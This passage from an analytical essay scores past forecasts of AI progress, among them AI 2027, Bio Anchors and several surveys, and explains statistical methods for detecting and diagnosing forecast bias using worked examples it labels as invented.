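People who expected very fast progress have come closer than most, but they overestimated the pace. *AI 2027* can be scored because it gave dates and numbers for 2025 and 2026. The team that wrote it has graded it more than once. An early grading put actual progress at about two thirds of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined.

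At 75% of the scenario's pace, events take a third longer than in the scenario. Sixteen months after publication, a pace of 70–90% put the world roughly two to five months behind the scenario.

The increase from two thirds may partly reflect a change in what the authors graded. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they dropped their old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and about computing power in late 2025. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research at the start of the scenario, and progress on that measure is much further behind than on the others.

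The individual misses went both ways. The scenario has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which the authors accept hasn't happened. They also think the leading American companies are less secure than the scenario described. But the scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the authors' preferred index shows a gap of about four. The scenario also underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, by Todd's account. That is an error of +0.77 doublings in a forecast many readers considered extreme.

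The scenario followed the path its authors thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later. Progress a few months behind the scenario is compatible with those medians, and may even be ahead of them, so it doesn't show that the authors expected progress to be too fast. They also graded the scenario themselves, but Todd, who had no part in writing it, counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

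Leaders of AI companies also predicted progress somewhat too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18, an error of zero to −12 months. Executives rarely define their claims precisely, so a rule like this depends heavily on which statements the scorer remembers. Their largest claim can't be scored yet. Murphy and colleagues summarize it as human-level or superhuman AI arriving between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the LEAP panel expected.

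### Revenue and use at work

Forecasts of revenue were too low in every group with a settled forecast, including the most bullish ones. The AI Digest median was 0.93 doublings too low after one year. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome, the lowest share on any question in the survey. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd.

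The superforecasters' question was still open in July. Revenue can fall, unlike a record benchmark score, so an early breach isn't final. It is still odd to get revenue wrong by so much, because companies disclose it often and its recent growth rate is easy to work out.

One forecast that could turn out too high is Todd's median of $225 billion for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all of that revenue, the total would have to more than double between July and December to reach the median. Todd's stated range includes lower figures.

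Forecasts of AI use at work look too low at first sight. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual share was 5.7%, which is 0.51 doublings higher.

The starting figure makes this result harder to interpret. LEAP had told its panellists that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours in November 2024. The economists behind that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Someone who expected growth from 2% to 4% was forecasting a doubling. If the true starting point was 4.1% and the 5.7% comes from a comparable measure, use grew only about 1.4-fold. In that case, forecasters underestimated the level of use and overestimated its growth. The revised range is too wide to tell whether this happened, so a forecaster who corrected for "underestimating adoption"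 might make the next forecast worse.

### Forecasts that were too high or about right

The largest set of settled questions about AI, and one of the oldest, dates from 2019, when Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus about AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. On the 69 that had settled by June 2023, forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and publications, and these errors offset each other. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

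When the Metaculus crowd expected too much progress, it often missed by a wide margin. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* finds that in these cases the outcome fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. For a well-calibrated crowd, an outcome between the 10th and 50th is four times as likely as one below the 10th. The crowd only narrowly beat chance in this tournament, with an average score of 0.70 against its usual 2.17 on comparable questions (higher is better).

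The overestimates are limited evidence about AI progress. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and contribute little to training AI. Counts of new papers over a few months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they cover an earlier period. A smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, with 34 settled questions, showed no bias in either direction.

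Forecasters have also overestimated how worried the public would be about AI. The AI Digest survey asked what share of Americans would name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2% and the outcome was 0.625%, an error of −1.68 doublings. Some respondents had expected job losses and fears about safety to push the figure above 5%.

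*AI 2027* made the same mistake. Its authors call public salience their biggest predictive error. They suspect they chose the wrong measure, because AI seems to them far more prominent than a year earlier, yet this survey shows no change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still counts this as a miss, and a scorer should too.

Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Todd predicted in March 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. This counts only slightly in forecasters' favour. People who expected slow progress and people who expected very fast progress could both have made the same forecast for 2026, so its success doesn't help show which group is right.

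### Which groups did better

AI experts have been more accurate than superforecasters on AI questions, at least until recently. On average, they gave the four XPT outcomes two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. In the first LEAP surveys, in 2025, they expected slightly more progress than superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences among the experts by group, comparing computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy specialists.

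The experts' advantage disappears when all 38 settled XPT questions are counted. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall, and the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Accuracy on these questions was not associated with any particular view of long-term risks.

By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to progress about as fast as experts did, and faster on one question. Their median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was slightly higher than the experts'. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If progress continues at anything like its recent pace, the superforecasters will score better than the experts on that question. Todd's conclusion that superforecasters underestimated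 AI the most covers the 18 months before October 2026, and it may already be out of date as a guide to whom to trust next.

The general public has the weakest record. In the XPT, a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The public also expected less progress than experts did on most of LEAP's questions.

The AI Digest respondents did best on benchmarks. They were volunteers recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, but the data don't show that these short timelines explain the good scores. On the AI benchmarks, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on average than those who expected them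 later (−0.014 against +0.059), and a gap that small could easily be chance. Both groups followed AI closely enough to answer a survey about it.

In the XPT, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. The median may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate on MATH or MMLU, so the XPT result is better evidence for extending trends than for predicting no change.

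### Errors by kind of question

The errors have a clear direction on two subjects, AI capabilities and revenue. Forecasts of test scores and mathematical feats have mostly been too low, by a lot in 2021 and 2022 and by less in 2025 among people who follow AI closely. Forecasts of revenue have been too low by large factors, even among enthusiasts. Forecasts of computing power, publications and public concern have been too high, and these outcomes depend on many things besides what AI can do. Applying the same correction to every AI forecast would therefore improve some and make others worse.

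Some of the settled questions also overlap, so they provide less separate evidence than their number suggests. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contests and the XPT, and the end-2025 FrontierMath score appears in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP. In the table below, a plus means the outcome was higher or came sooner than forecast.

| Kind of question | Direction and size of error | Settled questions |
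|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, forecasts from 2021–22 | Mostly too low; +1.94 in log odds on MATH in 2022; XPT superforecasters had given the results 7–20%, experts 21–44% | 7, on three benchmarks |
| Benchmarks at the end of 2025 | AI Digest: −0.55 to +1.03 in log odds, average +0.27; LEAP experts: +0.42 on FrontierMath | 5 |
| Benchmarks with deadlines still ahead | Too low so far: +1.94 in log odds on LiveCodeBench Pro; LEAP's 2026 time-horizon forecast almost reached in May | 0 |
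| Mathematical milestones | Too late: +28 years for researchers on a Millennium-type problem; XPT groups gave olympiad gold 2–9% | 2, both through early arrival |
| OpenAI's risk ratings | Too low: +35 to +70 points | 3 |
| Revenue of AI companies | Too low: +0.93 doublings (AI Digest), +0.77 (*AI 2027*) | 2 |
| AI use at work | Level too low: +0.51 doublings; growth perhaps too high | 1 |
| Pace of *AI 2027* | Scenario too fast: reality at 70–90% of its speed | 1 scenario, many predictions |
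| Statements by company leaders | Too early: 0 to −12 months on six-month claims | No formal count |
| Metaculus tournament | Benchmarks too low; computing power and publications too high; economic indicators slightly too high; no overall lean | 69 |
| Public concern about AI | Too high: −1.68 doublings | 1 |
| GDP and employment | About right: little effect forecast, little seen | No formal count |

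## Testing whether the errors share a direction

A forecaster whose errors are mostly positive may be biased or may just have been unlucky. Statistical tests measure how likely luck alone would be to produce such a record. They work best on many unrelated errors, which hardly any AI forecasters have.

The worked examples from here on use a new invented record. An invented forecaster predicted six quantities that grow by multiplication, such as companies' revenue, and made these signed errors, in doublings:

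+1.2, +0.8, +1.5, +0.4, +1.1, −0.2

The mean error is +0.8 doublings, so a typical outcome was about 1.7 times the forecast. The variance, which measures spread, is 0.38. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean (1.90) divided by one less than the number of errors.

### Quick tests for a short record

The sign test uses only the sign of each error, not its size. Without a bias, each error is as likely to be positive as negative, so six errors have 64 equally likely patterns of signs. Six of those patterns have exactly five positive errors and one has six, so the chance of at least five is 7/64, or about 0.11. This one-sided figure applies if you suspected underestimation before looking at the errors. If you would have found five negative errors just as notable, the figure doubles to about 0.22.

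A test of the mean uses the sizes too. The standard error of the mean, √(0.38/6) = 0.25, is roughly how far the average of six unrelated errors strays from the true bias. The mean is 3.2 times as large as that. An unbiased forecaster with six unrelated, normally distributed errors would reach a ratio that high only about 1% of the time. (With six errors, a ratio of 2.0 corresponds to a 5% chance.)

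This test gives much stronger evidence of bias than the sign test because the only negative error is small. But one very large miss can distort its result. If the +1.5 in this invented record were +6.0, the mean would nearly double, but the spread would grow by a larger factor and the ratio would fall to 1.7. A record with an error that large needs both tests.

Neither test shows a clear bias in the AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025. Four of the five errors were positive, and at least four would be positive by luck 19% of the time. The four errors measured in log odds average +0.27 with a standard error of 0.34, so the average is only 0.8 standard errors above zero.

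### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

With twenty or more settled forecasts, a forecaster can check whether the error depends on the forecast. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, did this by fitting a straight line to past results:

outcome = a + b × forecast

If the forecasts need no correction, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, apart from sampling error. If every forecast is too low by the same amount, a is positive and b is still 1. A slope above 1 means that the higher the forecast, the more it falls short. The test is whether the line with a = 0 and b = 1 fits significantly worse than the best-fitting line. If it does, separate tests of the mean error and the slope show which one is causing the poor fit.

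The same method splits the mean squared error into bias, slope error and scatter. One group's forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) for 1953–63 averaged $447.3 billion, while the actual figures averaged $458.1 billion. Bias accounted for 39% of the mean squared error and the wrong slope for 5%. Another 55% was scatter that no straight-line correction could remove.

Quantities with strong trends make this test too lenient. High forecasts go with high outcomes simply because both rise over time, so the slope comes out near 1 almost regardless of skill. When Mincer and Zarnowitz compared forecast changes with actual changes, the slope for the same GNP forecasts dropped from 0.95 to 0.68. AI revenue and time horizons grow much faster than GNP, so the regression should use growth since the forecast date:

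log₂(outcome ÷ starting figure) = a + b × log₂(forecast ÷ starting figure)

The starting figure has to be right, because errors in it tend to push the slope down.

Fitting the line the other way round, with the forecast depending on the outcome, is misleading because even ideal forecasts vary less than outcomes, which include surprises that nobody could have foreseen. An unbiased forecaster will therefore tend to underestimate the largest changes. Finding that forecasts were too low for the largest jumps in AI scores is not enough to show bias. A test for bias has to group the forecasts by what people predicted.

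The test is also worth running separately for each subject. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied it to quarterly surveys of economic forecasters that began in 1968. The inflation forecasts did very badly and tended strongly to be too low, while forecasts of several other variables did much better. AI forecasts have so far shown a similar split by subject.

### Testing probabilities and ranges

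For yes-or-no questions, the forecaster can fit the same line in log odds:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the forecast

With b = 1 and a = 0.8, events forecast at 20% happen about 36% of the time and events forecast at 50% happen 69% of the time, so the forecasts are too low. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, events forecast at 90% happen 82% of the time and events forecast at 10% happen 18% of the time, so the forecaster is overconfident in both directions.

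*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a simpler check, which is to sort forecasts into bins and see, for example, whether about 30% of the events in the 20–40% bin happened. This takes many forecasts, because with only ten in that bin, the share that happened will typically stray 14 percentage points from 30% by luck. For a short record, it is better to add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened. The 20 invented milestones at 10% each, for example, add up to two expected arrivals, and three came.

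When forecasters give a full distribution, you can test for bias by checking the percentile at which each outcome falls. A well-calibrated forecaster's outcomes are spread evenly over the percentiles, while a biased forecaster's cluster at one end. Two of Todd's five outcomes were above the stated range. If those ranges, like the ones LEAP asks for, left a 25% chance of the outcome exceeding the top number, a well-calibrated forecaster would have at least two such misses 37% of the time.

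The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a sharper test. If the probabilities that its participants gave to the AI results are the chances of progress at least as fast as what happened, each should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that n independent numbers of this kind add up to s or less is sⁿ/n!, for s up to 1. The superforecasters' probabilities for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY add up to 0.366, so the chance of a sum that low is 0.366³/6, or 0.8%. The domain experts' probabilities add up to 0.899, for which the chance is 12%.

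The superforecasters look biased, while the experts might only have been unlucky. But the three results may not be independent, because all three benchmarks test language models and the scores rose over the same three years. If the results count as one surprise, the superforecasters' chance of being that far off through bad luck would be about 12% instead of 0.8%.

### What shared causes do to the tests

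Suppose each error has three parts: the forecaster's bias, a surprise that affected every forecast in the set, and something particular to that question. The correlation between errors, r, is the shared surprise's fraction of the variance that is left after setting the bias aside. With n errors, the effective number of independent forecasts is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, the six invented errors count as 6/3.5, or about 1.7.

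The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's work on dependent experts, and Broomell and Budescu restate it in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. It applies both to several people's forecasts of one quantity and to one person's forecasts of several. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.5 even a thousand forecasts would count as fewer than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). The principle also applies to probabilities, although Jacobs's *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* can sometimes give only upper and lower limits for the equivalent number.

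Correlation also makes the variance estimated from the spread too low. A surprise that raises all six errors by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them, so the spread reflects only the part of the variance that the errors don't share. With r = 0.5, that part is half the variance, so the true variance is 0.38/(1 − 0.5) = 0.76. The standard error of the mean becomes √(0.76/1.7), or about 0.67, and the ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.2. Correcting the number of forecasts but not the variance would give a ratio of 1.7, which is still too high.

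The table repeats the calculation for the invented record using other correlations. The second column gives the typical size of a shared surprise that would produce each correlation r, given the spread in the record.

| r | Shared surprise, in doublings | Effective number | Standard error | Ratio | Chance of a ratio this high without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 1% |
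| 0.2 | 0.31 | 3 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.2 | 1.26 | 0.6 | 28% |

A correlation of only 0.2 is enough to turn strong evidence into borderline evidence.

Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the sign test to 64 forecasts for years in which GNP rose, and 43 of them underestimated the rise. If the forecasts were independent, at least that many would do so by chance only 0.4% of the time, and they thought chance was an unlikely explanation. But the 64 came from eight sets of forecasts covering the same years, so their errors may not have been independent. If the errors for the same year had a correlation of 0.82, eight forecasts would count as about 1.2 independent ones, and all 64 as about ten. At least seven out of ten would be underestimates by chance 17% of the time.

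Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, compared the errors of four leading GNP models over 1971–82 and found correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. Four models with errors this highly correlated provide as much information as 1.03 to 1.16 independent ones.

### Judging the correlation

Measuring r takes several sets of errors from different periods, because a shared surprise shifts a single set just as a bias would. If the average error varies from year to year by more than the spread within each year would explain, the excess comes from shared surprises. Even with several periods, the estimate can be poor. Clemen and Winkler estimated the correlations between the four GNP models from the latest five quarters and used them to weight the models. In one case this produced a combined forecast of −9.0% growth, when the individual forecasts ranged from 3.3% to 8.5% and actual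 growth was 6.8%.

So forecasters with short records have to estimate r by judgment, starting with what the errors have in common. If one model release settled several benchmark questions, the errors on those questions are nearly one error, and r is high.

Forecasts for different dates can miss together if they assume the same trend. Someone who wrongly assumed that AI progress would slow in 2026 will be too low on time horizons, benchmarks and perhaps revenue that year, and a forecast for the end of 2027 based on the same assumption will miss too. The correlation is lower here because each quantity also has its own causes. Revenue, for instance, depends on prices and sales as well as model capabilities.

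Forecasts can also share a source. The AI Digest survey gave respondents an outdated revenue figure that was 0.45 doublings too low, nearly half of the median forecast's total error of 0.93. Asking more respondents wouldn't have reduced that part of the error. Using different sources doesn't guarantee independence either. In Broomell and Budescu's model, two judges agree more closely when the pieces of information available to them are correlated. Two people who follow different benchmarks can therefore make the same mistake if the benchmarks rise together.

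There are two ways to estimate r from these considerations. One is to ask how large a shared surprise would have to be before it seemed far-fetched. If the invented forecaster thinks one unexpectedly good year for AI could easily push every outcome up by 0.6 doublings, the table gives an r of about 0.5. The other is to ask how much the expected error on one question would change after learning that the error on another was a full doubling higher than expected. If it would rise by half a doubling, r is again 0.5.

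It makes sense to estimate the correlation both directly and by another method, then average the results. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found that correlations people stated directly varied less than ones derived from other methods, and that averaging the results of several methods could improve the estimates further.

If some pairs of errors are more correlated than others, the formula uses the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose three of the six invented errors came from one model release and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, while every other pair has a correlation of 0.2. Three pairs at 0.8 and twelve at 0.2 average 0.32, so the six errors count as about 2.3 independent ones.

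It is therefore better to spread forecasts over time and subject. Thirty forecasts that all settle in one month, with r = 0.5, give less evidence than two independent ones, while six unrelated forecasts that settle in different years give as much evidence as six independent ones.

### Separating bias from noise and missing information

The tests so far check whether a bias exists. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) also estimates how much of a group's inaccuracy comes from bias. It explains the three parts of its model, known as BIN, with an example in which a forecaster has to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads, which is 25%.

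- A forecaster who mistakenly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and knows nothing else, gives 36%. This is bias.
- A forecaster who knows how the first toss landed gives 0% or 50%. The forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome, so this is information.
- A forecaster who has seen an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also gives 0% or 50%. This variation has nothing to do with the outcome, so it is noise.

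In the BIN model, noise has a narrower meaning than in a record of signed errors, where it also covers surprises that nobody could have foreseen. In the model, those surprises count as missing information.

Formally, an event happens when a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of all the evidence for and against it, is above zero. The forecaster forms an imperfect reading of that quantity, Z, and both have normal distributions. Then:

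- bias = the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*;
- information = the covariance of Z and Z*, which measures how far they move together;
- noise = the variance of Z minus that covariance.

A positive bias in this model means the probabilities are too high, whereas a positive error means they are too low. The hidden scale matters because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. A large bias pushes forecasts toward one end, where they have little room to vary, so noise measured in probabilities would look small.

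Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, part of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They used forecasts made 30 days before each question settled. Eliminating noise would have cut an ordinary group's Brier score by about half, eliminating bias would have cut it by about a quarter, and full information would have removed the rest. Superforecasters scored 0.08 and untrained individuals 0.19, and lower noise explained more of that gap than differences in bias and information combined. Even a probability course meant to reduce biases improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

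Change happened on about 19% of the questions, and most of the groups overestimated its probability. Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly underestimated change, so a bias correction that improved geopolitical forecasts could make AI forecasts worse.

In a follow-up study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. That suggests bias makes up a larger share of the error in group averages than in individual forecasts. Most AI forecasts on record are group medians, which probably behave similarly.

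The model needs data that AI forecasters don't have. Each comparison in the tournament used between 87 and 191 yes-or-no questions that had been open for no more than 180 days. They ranged from bond yields to Ebola, and the average correlation between people's predictions on different questions was only 0.12. The model assumes that events are independent. In simulations it still worked when that assumption was mildly or moderately violated, but Satopää and colleagues warn that macroeconomic events may all reflect one underlying process. The same may be true of AI benchmarks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 38 settled questions would also be too few.

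### What to conclude from each result

It is reasonable to treat the bias as real if the ratio of the mean to its standard error stays above about 2 even at the highest correlation the forecaster finds plausible. The invented record meets this threshold at r = 0 but not at r = 0.5, so the bias is only a suspicion. The best estimate is still +0.8 doublings, because correlation widens the uncertainty without moving the mean, but a true bias of zero fits the record as well as a true bias of +1.6. It makes sense to apply only part of the correction, which statisticians call shrinkage, and to look for a cause. The next forecasts will probably miss in the same way if the cause is a faulty assumption that is still in use, but they may not if it was a one-off surprise.

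If the ratio is low even at r = 0, as in the AI Digest survey, it is better not to adjust the forecasts. None of the 32 average errors that Clemen and Winkler calculated for the GNP models was significantly different from zero at the 5% level. When they adjusted the forecasts for those averages anyway, the combined forecasts became slightly less accurate. But a low ratio from five questions isn't evidence that the forecasters are unbiased, because a test with so few questions would detect only a large bias.

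If the slope differs from 1, adding the same amount to every forecast is the wrong correction. If outcomes fall outside the forecast ranges on both sides, the ranges should be widened but not shifted. An apparent bias in only one subject is a reason to change forecasts in that subject alone, and it is less convincing if the forecaster found it by searching through several subjects. Someone who tests ten unrelated subjects at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding a bias in at least one of them even if none exists.

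Forecasters can also look for signs of possible bias in forecasts that are still open by checking whether they keep revising the same forecast in the same direction.

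## Finding what caused the error

The right correction for an average error depends on what caused it. The invented forecaster's six errors averaged +0.8 doublings. Suppose all six forecasts looked one year ahead and the next one looks two years ahead. If the forecaster keeps starting from figures that are 0.8 doublings too low, the next forecast should go up by 0.8 doublings, or about 1.7-fold. If the forecaster's growth rates are too low by 0.8 doublings a year, the next forecast should go up by 1.6 doublings, or about threefold, because the shortfall builds up over two years. If all six forecasts used an outdated data source that the forecaster has since replaced, the next one needs no correction.

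### How each cause shows itself

Comparing forecasts of different lengths can show whether the starting level or the growth rate was wrong. In the invented example below, the two kinds of error, measured in doublings, are equal at one year but differ for shorter and longer forecasts.

| Cause | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level too low | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Growth rate too low | +0.25 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
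| Growth is speeding up | +0.1 | +0.5 | +2.0 |

Forecasters who make only one-year forecasts can't use this test, but they can check their starting figures against later data. Epoch AI did this for the AI Digest survey and found the outdated revenue baseline.

A lasting change in the growth rate can look like a temporary one. It shows up when forecasts that resolved before a certain date have no consistent bias, while later ones miss in the same direction by growing amounts. A speed-up on several benchmarks at once is unlikely to come from a fault in one of them, but it could still be temporary. In December 2025 Kokotajlo accepted that AI progress had sped up since 2024 but leaned towards expecting it to slow again. He argued in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that companies had only recently begun to scale up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error,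 and couldn't keep doing so at the same pace once it took up most of their training compute.

A straight-line forecast of exponential growth is slightly too low at first and much too low later. For benchmark scores, the shortfall is largest in the middle of the scale and shrinks near the top. If a forecaster is accurate on a nearly saturated test but too low on harder tests of the same skill, the accuracy is probably due to the first test's scores having little room left to rise.

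Many forecasts run in two steps, from inputs such as money and computing power to capability, and from capability to effects such as revenue. It helps to score each step separately. If computing power matched the forecast but test scores didn't, the forecaster misjudged how much capability the computing power would produce. If test scores matched but revenue or scientific results didn't, the forecaster misjudged what people could do with the capability. A belief about this second step was part of the reason Todd thought an early solution to a Millennium Prize Problem so unlikely. Todd expected the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights to be larger than it turned out to be.

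Caution is the hardest cause to detect, because it can't be seen unless the forecaster records the figure both before and after softening it. Lifland recorded both. In December 2025 his group's model gave him a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Once the milestone is reached, he can score both dates. If a forecaster's adjustments always move towards the conventional view and the unadjusted figures keep turning out closer, the forecaster is too cautious. Company leaders, who raise money on the promise of fast progress, may instead have an incentive to predict progress that is too fast.

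### Rerunning the old forecast with the true inputs

The most direct way to find the cause is to rebuild the old forecast as a calculation and run it again.

1. Write down each input and the value the forecaster gave it at the time. For a forecast made by gut feeling, use the starting figure and the growth rate that the forecast implies.
2. Rerun the calculation with every input at its true value. If the error disappears, the inputs were wrong. If it stays, the model was wrong, meaning the formula or reasoning that turned the inputs into a forecast.
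3. If the error only shrinks, both were wrong. Putting in the true values one at a time will show which inputs mattered most.

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success. About a month later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached roughly 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra reran her calculation from the same starting point, a horizon of five hours, with different growth rates.

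| Growth rate | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months (trend for 2019–2025) | 16 hours |
| Two doublings a year (her rule of thumb) | 20 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months (trend since 2024) | 43 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months (trend in 2025 alone) | 54 hours |

She had raised the 20 hours to 24 to allow for a possible speed-up, so her growth rate was the main problem. She also found a smaller mistake. She had dated the five-hour horizon to the start of January, but it belonged to a model released on November 24. An extra month of growth at the 2025 rate would turn 54 hours into about 66.

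All these growth rates were available in January, so a higher forecast was possible then. But the rerun may not explain the whole miss. Cotra now guesses that the horizon will be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone can measure it. METR's set of tasks is nearly saturated, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. This uncertainty makes it hard to tell a further speed-up from noise.

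### Bio Anchors: one weak input and several smaller ones

Cotra's earlier and more famous forecast was the 2020 Biological Anchors report, usually called Bio Anchors. Its median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, was around 2050. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then estimated when developers would be able to afford that much. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson's summary of his later model, describes the amount of computation needed as the most subjective factor in her model.

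Nobody can score Cotra's median yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, calls it about twenty years too late compared with current forecasts. But her inputs can be scored. She was roughly right about how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper. She was badly wrong about algorithms, which she expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, meaning efficiency roughly tripled every year.

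Cotra's estimate came mainly from a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved about every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built, and because it might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Measured in doublings of efficiency a year, the paper's rate was 0.75, Cotra's was 0.38 and the actual rate was 1.58. Her downward adjustment explains about a third of the shortfall, and the rest came from the choice of task. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

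A rough rerun shows how much this mattered. Astral Codex Ten estimates that reaching the target would take about a trillion times the effective compute of the best AI of 2020, where effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's model, which used similar growth rates to Cotra's, had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. The post-mortem gives the expected growth as 3.6-fold, but that is Epoch AI's figure for the actual growth in computation alone. Dividing 2.5 by 1.3 to remove the 30% annual gain from algorithms leaves computation growing about 1.9-fold a year.

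| Growth in computation | Growth from algorithms | Total growth a year | Years to cover the distance | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (forecast) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 1.9-fold (forecast) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 5.8-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 10.8-fold | 12 | 2032 |

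Algorithms were the largest single error by a small margin. Modest shortfalls in spending and prices, together with longer training runs, which neither model included, multiplied into a large error in computation. Correcting algorithms alone brings the date forward by 14 years, and correcting computation alone brings it forward by 12. Correcting both brings it forward by only 18, because each correction leaves less time for the other error to build up, so there is no single answer to how many of the 18 years were due to algorithms.

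John Crox did a fuller rerun in 2025 using Davidson's model, which also includes AI's own contribution to AI research. The model originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Using Epoch AI's measured growth rates moved the date to late 2034. Crox then also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This reduced the computation needed for full automation about 5,000-fold and moved the date to around 2030. The second change rests on judgment, and Crox calls it the more debatable of the two. He estimates that the measured growth rates account for only about half of the total shift.

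Even the measured part is slightly circular, because researchers estimate algorithmic progress from how much less computation a newer system needs to match an older one. When AI improves surprisingly fast, part of that improvement is therefore counted as faster algorithmic progress, and the "true input" will seem to explain the surprise.

Critics in 2020 and 2021 mostly attacked other parts of the report. One of Cotra's anchors was the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, most of it by nematode worms. Many readers found this absurd, but the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether this was good method or luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. That hasn't happened, though some critics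 think the gains since 2024 from letting models compute for longer before answering come close. Cotra's model had no term for these gains, but they are probably too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude.

One reader of the post-mortem suggested another explanation, that social pressure had more or less decided the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The rerun can't rule this out, because it shows only which number was wrong, not why she chose it.

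### Todd's forecasts: halfway between two trends

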